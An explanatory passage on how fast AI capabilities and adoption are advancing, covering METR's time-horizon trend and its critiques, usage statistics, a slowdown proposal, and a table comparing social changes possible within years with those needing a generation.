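Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time in METR's public tests was doubling about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At the current pace, an error that large would shift the date at which AI reaches any given task length by only about four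 months.

The trend may not have been equally steep throughout, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

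A more serious doubt is whether tests resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimated length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If these ratios stayed constant, AI's performance on real work would be only about a year and a half behind its performance on tests. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay.

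AI also does worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this weakness lasts, courts, schools and parents may have more time to adapt than software companies do.

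Figures on everyday use still mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that generative AI assisted with 5.7% of American work hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in autumn 2023 to nearly 10% in August 2025. Both shares are rising quickly from a low base, and the data predate the models of 2026. In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American unemployment was still below 5%, and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to AI.

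These findings are compatible with METR's. Both sides expected organisations to adopt AI gradually before strong AGI, so slow adoption in 2025 is weak evidence of what would happen after it. The evidence supports planning for slow adoption in most workplaces over the next year or two, while taking seriously the chance that compressed progress begins before the end of the decade.

Governments and companies could also choose to slow AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. That would give institutions more than a decade to prepare, if the countries involved kept to it.

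### What could happen within years, and what needs a generation

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests judging the pace by whether labour markets, schools and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Some institutions could adapt while others are overwhelmed, and even in the fastest scenario some changes would not happen until people grew up or grew old.

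| Scenario | Possible within a few years | Needs about a generation or longer |
|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | More lawsuits, applications and essays written with AI; more AI companions; fewer junior jobs in some offices | Hospitals and courts redesigned around AI; a much older or smaller population |
| Compressed progress | New treatments and weapons arriving before legislatures have rules for them; skills losing their value in mid-career | Proof that people can live to 150; settled customs for marriages that might last a century |
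| Full replacement | Most people losing their jobs; governments and firms needing people much less | A population that never expected to work reaching middle age |

The effects in the middle column can begin as soon as individuals, companies or governments change what they do. Those in the right column are slower because they mostly depend on births, childhood and ageing. Cohort replacement changes attitudes slowly for the same reason, although people can change their minds sooner. A fall in births in 2027 would reach primary schools within about five years but would not reduce the number of 30-year-olds until 2057.

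Nobody will know until the 2040s how people who have talked to AI since infancy turn out as adults. A child born in December 2026 will turn 18 in December 2044. If a century of technical progress took a decade throughout her childhood, she would have lived through about 180 years of progress, while Americans would have held five presidential elections.
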